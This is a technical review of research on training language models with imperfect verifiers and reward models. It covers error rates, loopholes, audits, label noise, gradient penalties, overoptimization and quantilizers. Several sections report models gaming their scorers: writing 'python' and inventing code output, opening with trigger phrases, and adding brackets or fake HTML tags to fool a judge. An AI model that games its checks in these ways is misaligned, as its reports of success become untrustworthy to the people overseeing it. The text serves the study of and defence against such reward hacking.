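How the errors are distributed within a group also matters. Lv and colleagues argue that reversing individual verdicts would do less harm than reversing every verdict on a problem. Plesner and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, found the opposite. Reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups kept the best score within 2 points of training without errors.

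The disagreement may come from how GRPO handles ties, since Lv and colleagues used PPO. If all eight answers in a group are correct, reversing all eight verdicts still leaves a tie, which GRPO ignores. Reversing only one verdict gives that answer an advantage of −2.65, even though it is as good as the others.

Gupta and Joshi also describe experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, in which random errors caused losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. These experiments used a KL penalty and a fixed training length but left out update clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far one update can change the probability of a response. Restoring the clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

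### When the model can cause the error

In the cases so far, the errors were random, so the model could not influence which wrong answers passed. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random errors with systematic ones, which depend on some feature of the question or response, such as a keyword. A model can learn to produce or avoid that feature.

They used arithmetic problems with three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new problems throughout training, so the models couldn't memorize answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for up to 500 steps, with four responses to each problem, and added specific errors to an exact verifier. The table shows percent accuracy on 500 new problems.

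| Verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Exact | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 20% of wrong answers | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 20% of correct answers | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects answers with a common formula layout | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
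| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Qwen lost at most 3.4 points to random errors, but OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic rejections also did little lasting harm, because the models learned to avoid the rejected format. Even a verifier that rejected every correct answer written in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

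Systematically accepting any response that contained a trigger word did much more damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models began their responses with that word and still mostly solved the problems properly. Once every response contained the word, they all earned the same reward of 1, so the models stopped learning. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code-like text and then made up its output, and the reward reinforced this habit along with the word.

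Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with a trigger's conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage using the exact verifier, then average it over the responses that contain the trigger. For example, if two of four responses are correct, the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that appears only in a wrong response has a conditional advantage of −1, and one that appears in one correct and one wrong response has 0.

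They then trained OLMo separately on 51 three-word triggers. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Triggers that accompanied good work spread along with it, and learning then stalled. Triggers that accompanied bad work caused a collapse if they were common at the start, but usually disappeared if they were rare. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions, which contained the phrase, instead of answering the question.

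This makes a verifier's error rate a poor guide to the harm it will do. Egashira and colleagues' verifier initially accepted fewer wrong answers when it allowed near misses on only one side of the true value than when it allowed them on both sides. Training with the one-sided verifier still went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model to err in one direction. By contrast, an already instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole had no effect.

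Models also find loopholes that nobody planted. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, phrases that sound like the start of a solution could sway the judge, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:". In another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. But some systematic errors are harmless because the model never learns to exploit them. Faulty tests for one set of programming problems raised training rewards by 8 points without changing accuracy on other problems.

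### A loophole that pays half the time

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable, so that a wrong answer containing the word passed only some of the time. When the trigger worked 80% of the time, learning was much slower but the models didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about 100 steps. When the trigger worked half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and learned almost as fast as with an exact verifier.

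Gupta and Joshi attribute this to the trigger's low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on which responses are truly correct, so making the trigger less reliable doesn't directly change it. Average rewards explain the result better. A trigger that works half the time earns 0.5, while an honest policy can eventually earn about 0.9. At the start, when honest answers earned only about 0.2, the trigger would have earned more. Honest accuracy probably improved before the models had learned to use the trigger.

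We can work out when such a loophole is attractive under a verifier with random errors. Let ρ⁺ be 0.2 and ρ⁻ be 0.3 for ordinary answers, and suppose the loophole passes half the time. It earns 0.5 on average. An always-correct policy earns 0.7, so a learner that can find this policy should give up the loophole. But a policy that is correct only 10% of the time earns

0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25,

so on problems this hard, the loophole pays twice as much as honest work.

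The two are equal when honest accuracy is 60%. With exact verdicts on ordinary answers, they would be equal at 50%, so the random errors make the loophole more attractive. If the same errors also affected the loophole's verdicts, its average reward would be 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the break-even accuracy would return to 50%. Noise that affects every verdict equally doesn't change which policy earns the most reward. To discourage the loophole, we have to make the loophole itself unreliable, which works only if the model has a better honest option.

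### What a verifier's own verdicts can't reveal

If an engineer knows the rates of random error, she can correct for them by replacing each verdict r with

(r − ρ⁺)/J.

In the example, the corrected reward is 1.6 for an acceptance and −0.4 for a rejection. On average, correct answers then earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, as they would with an exact verifier. Gupta and Joshi report that related corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward in one study, and up to 6.7 points with reward models in another. With GRPO, the correction has to come after the division by the spread, because the division would otherwise cancel it.

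But this correction does not stop a model from exploiting a loophole. A trigger that always works would earn 1.6, more than a correct answer, and one that works half the time would earn 0.6. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of these corrections against errors that a model can exploit.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), show that the problem isn't specific to this formula. They consider a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. They prove that no correction based only on the training record (the prompts, responses, verdicts, and the model's parameters and gradients) can guarantee that accepted wrong answers become less likely without making correct ones less likely too.

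Suppose the verifier accepts both A and B, but only one is correct. The correction has to make the wrong answer less likely without making the correct one less likely. The verifier gives the same verdicts whichever answer is correct, so the record and the correction are also the same, and the correction must fail in at least one of the two cases. Choosing the correction at random doesn't help, because the choice doesn't depend on which answer is correct.

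The argument also applies to noise and rounding. Random noise contains no information about whether A or B is correct, and rounding a pass-or-fail verdict to 0 or 1 changes nothing. Rounding graded scores can remove a wrong response's small lead over a correct one, but the engineer needs another source of information, such as the handwritten prompts that Viswanathan and colleagues used, to tell which leads are meaningless.

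The theorem rules out only a guarantee that holds whichever accepted answers are correct. Such methods may still work, because an engineer often knows enough about a task to exclude some possibilities. A KL penalty doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong, but it helps if the reference model rarely games the verifier. Moya and colleagues show that if the policy's average KL divergence from the reference is K, its probability of gaming can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2). When K is 0.02, that is at most 10 percentage points.

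### What audits add

Suppose an engineer audits a random half of the answers a verifier accepts, checking whether each is really correct, and gives zero reward to those that are wrong. A loophole that always fools the verifier now gets an average reward of 0.5, while a correct answer still gets 1. Random audits lower the reward only for wrong answers, which adding noise to every verdict can't do.

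Egashira and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. They replaced the faulty verifier with the exact one on some training steps. With the exact verifier on every second step, the "python" trigger worked about half the time, and training didn't collapse. With it on every tenth step, the trigger still worked about 90% of the time, and training collapsed only slightly later than with the faulty verifier alone. For triggers that had stalled learning without causing a collapse, such as "Certainly", using the exact verifier on every tenth step mostly solved the problem. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

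Moya and colleagues use audits to push the policy away from wrong answers that the verifier accepted. They also remove the part of each correction that would slow the growth in total acceptance. Because their verifier accepts all correct answers, any drop in accepted wrong answers must then come with an equal rise in correct ones.

They tested this method on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with those two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint would produce a wrong answer that passed the verifier. Before applying the method, they trained the model on a mix of 30% correct responses, 30% wrong responses that passed the verifier and 40% that it rejected.

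After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to the test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With audits of every accepted response, 97.2% were correct, and with audits of a random quarter, 95.2% were. A quarter can be enough because an engineer can give each discovered error four times the weight, which keeps the average correction the same but makes it noisier. The experiment had only one loophole and error-free audits, so real tasks may need more auditing.

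How much auditing a task needs may also depend on how common gaming is at the start. In a simpler simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of initially accepted responses that were wrong, while the verifier rewarded all accepted responses equally. At 10%, accuracy and reward both rose. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. How much an update strengthens an accepted response depends partly on how often the model already gives it. In a model with one correct response, one exploit and one rejected response, the exploit's probability grows relative to the correct response's whenever the exploit is already more common.

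### Why random rewards sometimes seem to work

Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, even though random rewards have a J of zero and so shouldn't improve accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

Random rewards did much less in other settings. Shao and colleagues found that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the AIME 2025 math competition, which took place after the model's release. In the Python experiment from *Rate or Fate?*, training at J = 0 raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Lv and colleagues found that training a general-purpose Qwen model failed when they reversed the rewards on half the problems.

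Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to update clipping, which can favor whatever the model already tends to write. Suppose the algorithm stops pushing a word's probability once it has changed by 20%. A word with a probability of 0.9 then has limits of 0.72 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit matters. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, but clipping restricts only the downward pushes, so the probability tends to rise. On this account, clipping strengthened the Qwen model's tendency to reason in a code-like style.

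Training without clipping would test this explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. Gupta and Joshi cite work that found that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipping under random rewards mainly changes entropy, a measure of how varied the model's outputs are.

Less varied outputs can be more accurate without any new learning. Egashira and colleagues raised the untrained Qwen model's accuracy on their arithmetic task from 20.6% to 53.3% by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word. The model couldn't have memorized the answers, because the problems were new. But this effect can explain a gain from random rewards only if the benchmark test used a fairly high temperature, because at a low temperature the untrained model would already have given its most likely answers.

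*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that the benchmark was already in the Qwen model's training data. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark that wasn't in the Qwen model's training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that memorization inflated the MATH-500 results, though it doesn't explain how random rewards lead the model to produce memorized answers.

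*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for that mechanism inside the model and describes layers that switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats questions the model got wrong before training and right afterward as leaked. This assumes part of what it needs to show, because better reasoning could also explain the change.

A model's existing skill could also matter without memorization. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that random rewards helped both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on some logic tasks they were already good at. Random rewards didn't help Llama on math, and they didn't help either model on harder logic problems. So memorization of math benchmarks can't be the only explanation, and the effect isn't limited to Qwen. *Exploration vs Exploitation* also argues against contamination, because the datasets it used for training don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math.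 That is weaker evidence, since the test problems could still have leaked.

Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. A cleaner test would be to train several model families with and without clipping, then evaluate them on new problems at the same temperature.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend training a comparison model on random rewards in any study of noisy verifiers. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, this comparison shows that at most 7.7 of the 29.1 points could be due to the correctness of the rewards. Such a comparison would be useful for much of this research, because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

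## Noisy training labels and flatter solutions

In supervised learning, a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer. Random errors in a verifier's verdicts mostly slow reinforcement learning, but adding random errors to labels can improve what a supervised model learns. A large model can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the noise influences which one it learns. A related method, which penalizes steep gradients directly instead of adding noise, reduces gaming in language models.

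### How noise moves a model that already fits

Take a model with two parameters, a and b, whose output is f = ab, and suppose the label is 1. Every pair with ab = 1 fits perfectly, but some pairs are more sensitive to small changes in the parameters. If b rises by 0.1, the output rises by 0.1 when a = b = 1, by 0.2 when a = 2 and b = 0.5, and by 1 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. A solution is called flat if small changes in the parameters barely affect the error, and sharp if they affect it a lot.

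Gradient descent repeatedly moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error. If the step size is η and the error is r = ab − label, one update is

a → a − ηrb and b → b − ηra.

Squaring and subtracting gives the effect on the imbalance between the two parameters:

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

Without noise, r falls to zero and the parameters stop at the first fit they reach. If we add fresh noise at every step, so that the label is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the error never settles at zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking. Since ab stays near 1 on average, the parameters drift toward a = b = 1, or toward a = b = −1 if they started negative.

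This drift is slow. With η = 0.1, a model near a = 2 and b = 0.5 removes about 40% of its error at each step, but the noise takes up to 300 steps to halve the imbalance.

The general result uses the gradient of the model's output, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each parameter. In the example the gradient is (b, a), and its squared length is a² + b². Among the perfect fits, this is smallest at a = b = ±1. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved that a perfect fit is stable under label noise only if it is a local minimum, among perfect fits, of

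(1/n) × Σ |∇f(xᵢ)|²,

the average squared gradient over the n training examples.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, showed that the noise can also carry a model a long way from its first fit. For small steps, training behaves as if the loss included this average squared gradient multiplied by λ/4, where

λ = ησ²/B,

σ² is the variance of the noise and B is the number of examples in each update. Larger steps and smaller batches therefore strengthen the effect.

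### When a flatter solution is a better one

In the two-parameter example, flatness doesn't improve the predictions, because every pair with ab = 1 gives the same output. Flatness can matter in models where different fits give different predictions on new data.

In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied a model that multiplies each input by the square of a parameter and adds up the results. The penalty from label noise is then roughly proportional to the sum of these squares, which favors solutions that use few inputs. If only a few inputs matter, training with label noise identifies them even when there are far fewer examples than inputs. Adding equal random noise to every parameter doesn't identify them, because that noise is just as large at simple solutions as at complicated ones. In an image-recognition test with large batches, label noise improved results by around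 15%, compared with 2% for noise added to the parameters.

Blanc and colleagues saw a similar effect when they fitted small networks to points on a graph. The fitted curve depended on the random starting parameters when there was no label noise, but with noise the networks came close to joining the points with straight lines. In one comparison, the curve's length was about 5.2 without noise and 4.3 with it, and much of the simplification came long after the network had fitted the points.

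Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* that label noise moves a simple network out of a "lazy" regime, where its parameters hardly leave their starting values, into a "rich" one, where it learns useful features. But developers usually train language models with Adam, which scales each parameter's step separately. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise, Adam reduces a different measure of sharpness than SGD does.

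Label noise can even make solutions sharper when some outputs have noisier labels than others. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) found this in four kinds of model. Gradient descent tends toward solutions where the noise causes the least fluctuation, and when the noise is uneven, these aren't necessarily the flattest.

### Fresh noise and fixed mistakes

The drift depends on fresh noise at every step. Blanc and colleagues point out that adding this noise is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with its label slightly too high and the other with its label slightly too low. No model can fit both copies, so the parameters keep moving.

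If a label is wrong in the same way every time, its errors don't cancel out. If the label in the two-parameter example is always 1.3, the model learns ab = 1.3, its error reaches zero and the drift stops. Large networks can fit even completely random labels, so they can also memorize fixed wrong labels.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested the effect of wrong reference answers in math training. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose, with a measurable loss at 20% to 30%. When every reference answer was wrong, accuracy was 8.6% lower on MATH-500 and 11.4% lower on the harder AIME problems than after training on correct answers.

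### Label smoothing

A classifier assigns a probability to each possible class. Label smoothing trains it toward a target slightly below 100% for the labeled class and spreads the rest evenly. In the notation of *MaxSup* (2025), with K classes and a smoothing factor α, the targets are

(1 − α) + α/K for the labeled class, and α/K for each of the others.

With four classes and α = 0.1, the target is 92.5% for the labeled class and 2.5% for each of the others. An ordinary label always rewards the model for becoming more confident in the labeled class, whereas a smoothed label penalizes confidence above 92.5%.

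On average, the loss is the same as if we replaced the label with a randomly chosen class 10% of the time. Label smoothing is therefore label noise with the randomness averaged out. It still discourages extreme confidence, but it lacks the random jolts that caused the drift in the two-parameter example. (Averaging the noise there would simply have restored the label to 1.)

*Regularization of ML models for Earth systems by using longer model timesteps* (2025) lists image classification, speech recognition and the original Transformer language model as cases where label smoothing improved accuracy. It also notes that some amounts of smoothing worsen calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For example, a model that is right 99% of the time but reports 92.5% confidence is underconfident. Uniform smoothing ignores similarities between classes, since it treats "dog"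 and "chair" as equally plausible labels for a picture of a cat. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) describes methods that vary the amount of smoothing from one example to the next.

### Penalizing steep gradients to reduce gaming

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of flatness to proxy rewards. If a slight change in a response, such as a few extra brackets, greatly raises its score, the scorer has probably made a mistake, because real quality rarely changes so abruptly.

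The formal argument has three steps. First, penalizing the gradient of expected reward steers training toward policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. Second, such policies rarely produce two similar responses with very different scores. Third, if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, a large difference in their scores is evidence of an error in the proxy.

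Let P be the probability that two responses from the policy are within a distance δ of each other but have proxy scores more than K apart. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, the reward model's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

2 × [S(K) − S(Lδ)]² × P, where S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

With K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, this is about 0.02, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing at random. The second step also assumes that actions are continuous with normally distributed noise, which doesn't describe text. The theory is therefore better as motivation than as a guarantee, and most of the evidence has to come from the experiments.

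The algorithm computes the gradient g₁ of the training loss on a batch of responses. It temporarily moves the parameters a small distance ε × g₁, which makes the loss worse, and computes a second gradient, g₂, on the same responses. It then restores the parameters and updates them using

g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε.

The second term is large where the gradient changes quickly, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In the math experiments γ and ε were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to g₂. The extra computation takes little time. In one set-up, the penalty lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

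Ackermann and colleagues compared this penalty with the usual KL penalty on Qwen2.5 models. They trained some on general instructions with a reward model and others on GSM8K math problems, where either a program or a small language model scored the answers. The table shows win rates against reference responses for the instructions and true accuracy for the math, all in percent.

| Task and scorer | Model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
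|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Math, program | 0.5B | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Math, program | 1.5B | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Math, language-model judge | 0.5B | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Math, language-model judge | 1.5B | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

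The gradient penalty did best in every row, and it helped most with the language-model judge, which was the easiest scorer to game. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned to raise its score from the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as the gaming began. But even with the penalty, both models did worse when trained with the judge than models trained on the program's verdicts with no penalty.

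The comparison with KL is less conclusive for math. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of the KL penalty for the instruction task but reused a conservative value for GSM8K, and the gradient-penalty runs had a higher learning rate. On the instruction task, they repeated the whole process three times for the 1.5B model, and the gradient penalty beat KL each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move, while a gradient penalty lets it move far as long as it avoids steep regions of the reward.

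Further evidence comes from a variant of the KL penalty that periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. In a summarization task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. Between replacements, the reward leveled off while the gradient, the sharpness and the reward model's prediction error kept falling. Simply weakening the KL penalty didn't produce the same improvement. But for the larger of two Qwen models, replacing the reference made almost no difference.

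A gradient penalty can't help against an exploit that is flat. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this but know of no proxy reward with the problem. Egashira and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted any response containing "Certainly". It may have this problem, because the gradient is zero once every response contains the word.

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) also sought flat solutions directly, but to preserve the variety of a model's answers. It used sharpness-aware minimization, which takes the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is worse. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen math model, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while single-attempt accuracy fell from 15.6% to 15.2%. The 256-attempt gain is within the margin of error, but that score rose in all six combinations of two models and three training algorithms. The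 solution was also much flatter by the paper's measure, since small random changes to the parameters raised the loss by 0.06 instead of 0.44.

### Whether noisy rewards have the same effect

Neither Ackermann and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues added noise to the rewards. No one seems to have shown that reward noise produces flatter policies in language models, or that it reduces gaming by doing so.

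Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, discuss the idea but say they didn't measure flatness. Noise also didn't improve their main model. When they reversed the verdicts on 5% to 30% of groups, its average score late in training was 0.5 to 2 points lower than with an exact verifier, and at 40% it was 8.4 points lower. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* found benefits from reward noise in robot-control tasks, but attributes them to more varied behavior.

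There is also a reason to doubt that the effect carries over. In supervised learning, label noise moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the model's output. In policy-gradient training, reward noise moves them in proportion to the gradient of the log-probability of the response. For a policy that gives one of two responses with probability p, controlled by a single logistic parameter, the average square of that gradient is

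p(1 − p).

This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. If training drifts toward policies that the noise affects least, reward noise would favor a policy that nearly always gives the same response, even if that response is an exploit.

The analogous effect can do harm in another kind of reinforcement learning, where agents learn to predict future reward partly from their own later predictions. In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) extended the analysis of label noise to this setting and found an extra term that pushes the network toward representing consecutive situations too similarly. Adding an explicit penalty against this similarity improved performance by about 60% on a set of harder control tasks.

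### What noisy human preferences do

The preference labels that reward models learn from are mostly fixed before training, and estimates of how many are wrong vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used an automatic tool that flagged 39% of the 321,600 pairs in the widely used HH-RLHF dataset as possibly mislabeled. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from the UltraFeedback dataset. Neither figure is a true error rate, since the tool and the reward model can also be wrong and some pairs have no clearly better response.

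If mistakes are equally likely on every pair, they do surprisingly little damage. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 90% of the time, and 20% of the labels are then flipped at random. A now wins

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%

of the comparisons. The reward model learns a score gap of about 1.0 instead of 2.2, but it still ranks A higher.

Afsharrad and colleagues ran a harsher test with their graded preferences, replacing half of the training labels with random ones. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With all labels random, it was 53.2%, close to chance.

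Policies that learn from preferences without a separate reward model can be more fragile. The best-known method of this kind is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the policy more likely to give the preferred response in each pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that ordinary DPO deteriorated quickly as the share of flipped labels rose, while versions designed for noisy labels held up moderately well. One of these, described in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), assumes a known flip rate ε and uses the corrected loss

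[(1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the opposite label]/(1 − 2ε).

Like the correction for a verifier with known error rates, this removes the bias on average, but it fails as ε approaches 0.5.

Randomly flipping labels can occasionally help a little. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) also collected labels for which of two preferences was stronger. Flipping some of these labels slightly raised one method's accuracy on data similar to its training set, probably by reducing overfitting. But flipping half of them lowered the resulting policies' win rates.

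Real labeling mistakes are often systematic, though. *CleanRM* (2026) gives the example of annotators who value emotional validation and choose a comforting response over a better one. If 60% of annotators do this on a certain kind of question, the reward model learns to score comforting responses about 0.4 higher on those questions. More labels of the same kind would only make the model more confident in this preference, and a policy trained on its scores would learn to comfort people instead of giving better answers.

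Many experiments miss this problem because they simulate noise by swapping the labels on randomly chosen pairs, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does. *CleanRM* instead combines the noisy labels with a small set of reliable ones. Like audits of a verifier, the reliable labels can reveal a shared mistake that the noisy labels alone can't.

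## Choosing a good option instead of the best-scoring one

When annotators share a mistake, the highest-scoring response is especially likely to be one the reward model overrates. An engineer who can't get better labels can keep the scores and use mild optimization, which means choosing a response that scores well rather than the one that scores highest.

### How the top score selects errors

Suppose a reward model scores 100 responses, and each score is the response's true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.5 above average, half from quality and half from error. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the highest score will be about 5.6 above average, with 4.5 of that from error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows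 that quality and error contribute to the top score's lead over the average in proportion to their variances.

In this model, looking through more responses still improves quality, only by less than the scores suggest. Quality can fall if the highest scores go to bad responses. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible responses:

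| Response | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Always choosing the highest-scoring response means always choosing the exploit, even though the scores have a 0.88 correlation with quality across the model's ordinary outputs. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, chooses the exploit more often as n grows. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one draw to 0.84 with four, then falls to 0.81 with ten and 0.47 with 100, while the average score keeps rising.

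Gao and colleagues called this overoptimization and measured it in language models. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true objective and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized a policy against each small model. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the true gain closely followed

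d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly it starts to hurt. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), so halving β while keeping α the same doubles both the distance at the peak and the gain there. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from up to 1,000 draws per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

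In their experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't improve true quality at any given distance. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

They found no neat formula for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no policy can gain more than

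s × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so optimizing beyond what the data supports adds nothing and risks exploiting errors. There is also a method whose gain has almost the same form, with √M in place of M. Together, the two results suggest that ten times as much data justifies between three and ten times as many draws in best-of-n.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. For the smallest model, √(ln M), where M is the number of preferences, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, while M itself explained 57.1%. But ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports steeply diminishing returns from more data better than it supports this exact formula. The pattern persisted when noise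 reversed a third of the preferences. They only selected or reweighted existing responses, and leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

### Sampling from the top fraction

An engineer usually can't see true quality, so she doesn't know where it peaks. One simple precaution is satisficing, which means taking any action that scores above some threshold. But this rule doesn't specify which acceptable action to take. If any action is acceptable, then so is the highest-scoring one, and so is building another agent that maximizes the score.

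Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more definite rule in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. Her quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a human would take each one. It ranks the actions by score, keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base probability, and picks one of these actions at random in proportion to their base probabilities.

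This limits the harm from errors in the score, wherever they are. Let p(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, which is zero or positive and which the score leaves out. The quantilizer takes each action in the top fraction with probability p(a)/q and never takes the others. (An action on the boundary gets only part of this.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so

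expected cost ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] × c(a) = (base distribution's expected cost)/q.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely actions, and the one with the highest score causes 10,000 units of harm. The others cause none. Picking at random from this base distribution causes 10 units of harm on average, and maximizing the score causes 10,000. A 10% quantilizer picks at random from the 100 highest-scoring actions, so it causes 100 on average.

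Best-of-n gives a similar guarantee, because the chance of drawing an action at least once in n tries is at most n times its base probability. In the example, the average cost is just under 100 for best-of-10 but about 6,300 for best-of-1,000.

*When to use quantilization* explains that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher average score. A rule that made any action more than 1/q times as likely would break the guarantee if all the hidden harm came from that action. Within that limit, the quantilizer puts as much probability as possible on the highest-scoring actions. Lowering the scores of unusual actions isn't enough if the agent then always takes the highest-scoring action, because all the hidden harm might come from that one.

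The best q depends on how much there is to gain. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the base distribution's expected hidden cost is k, a quantilizer guarantees an average true value of at least

1 − q/2 − k/q.

When k is 0.02, the best choice is q = 0.2, which guarantees 0.8. Sampling from the whole base distribution would give only 0.48, and a 1% quantilizer guarantees nothing better than −1. When k is 0.5 or more, the best choice is to sample from the whole base distribution.

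### Where the guarantee is weak

The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions, so the natural substitute is a model trained to imitate people. Such a model may sometimes imitate a bad person, and selecting for unusually capable outputs can make dangerous ones more common.

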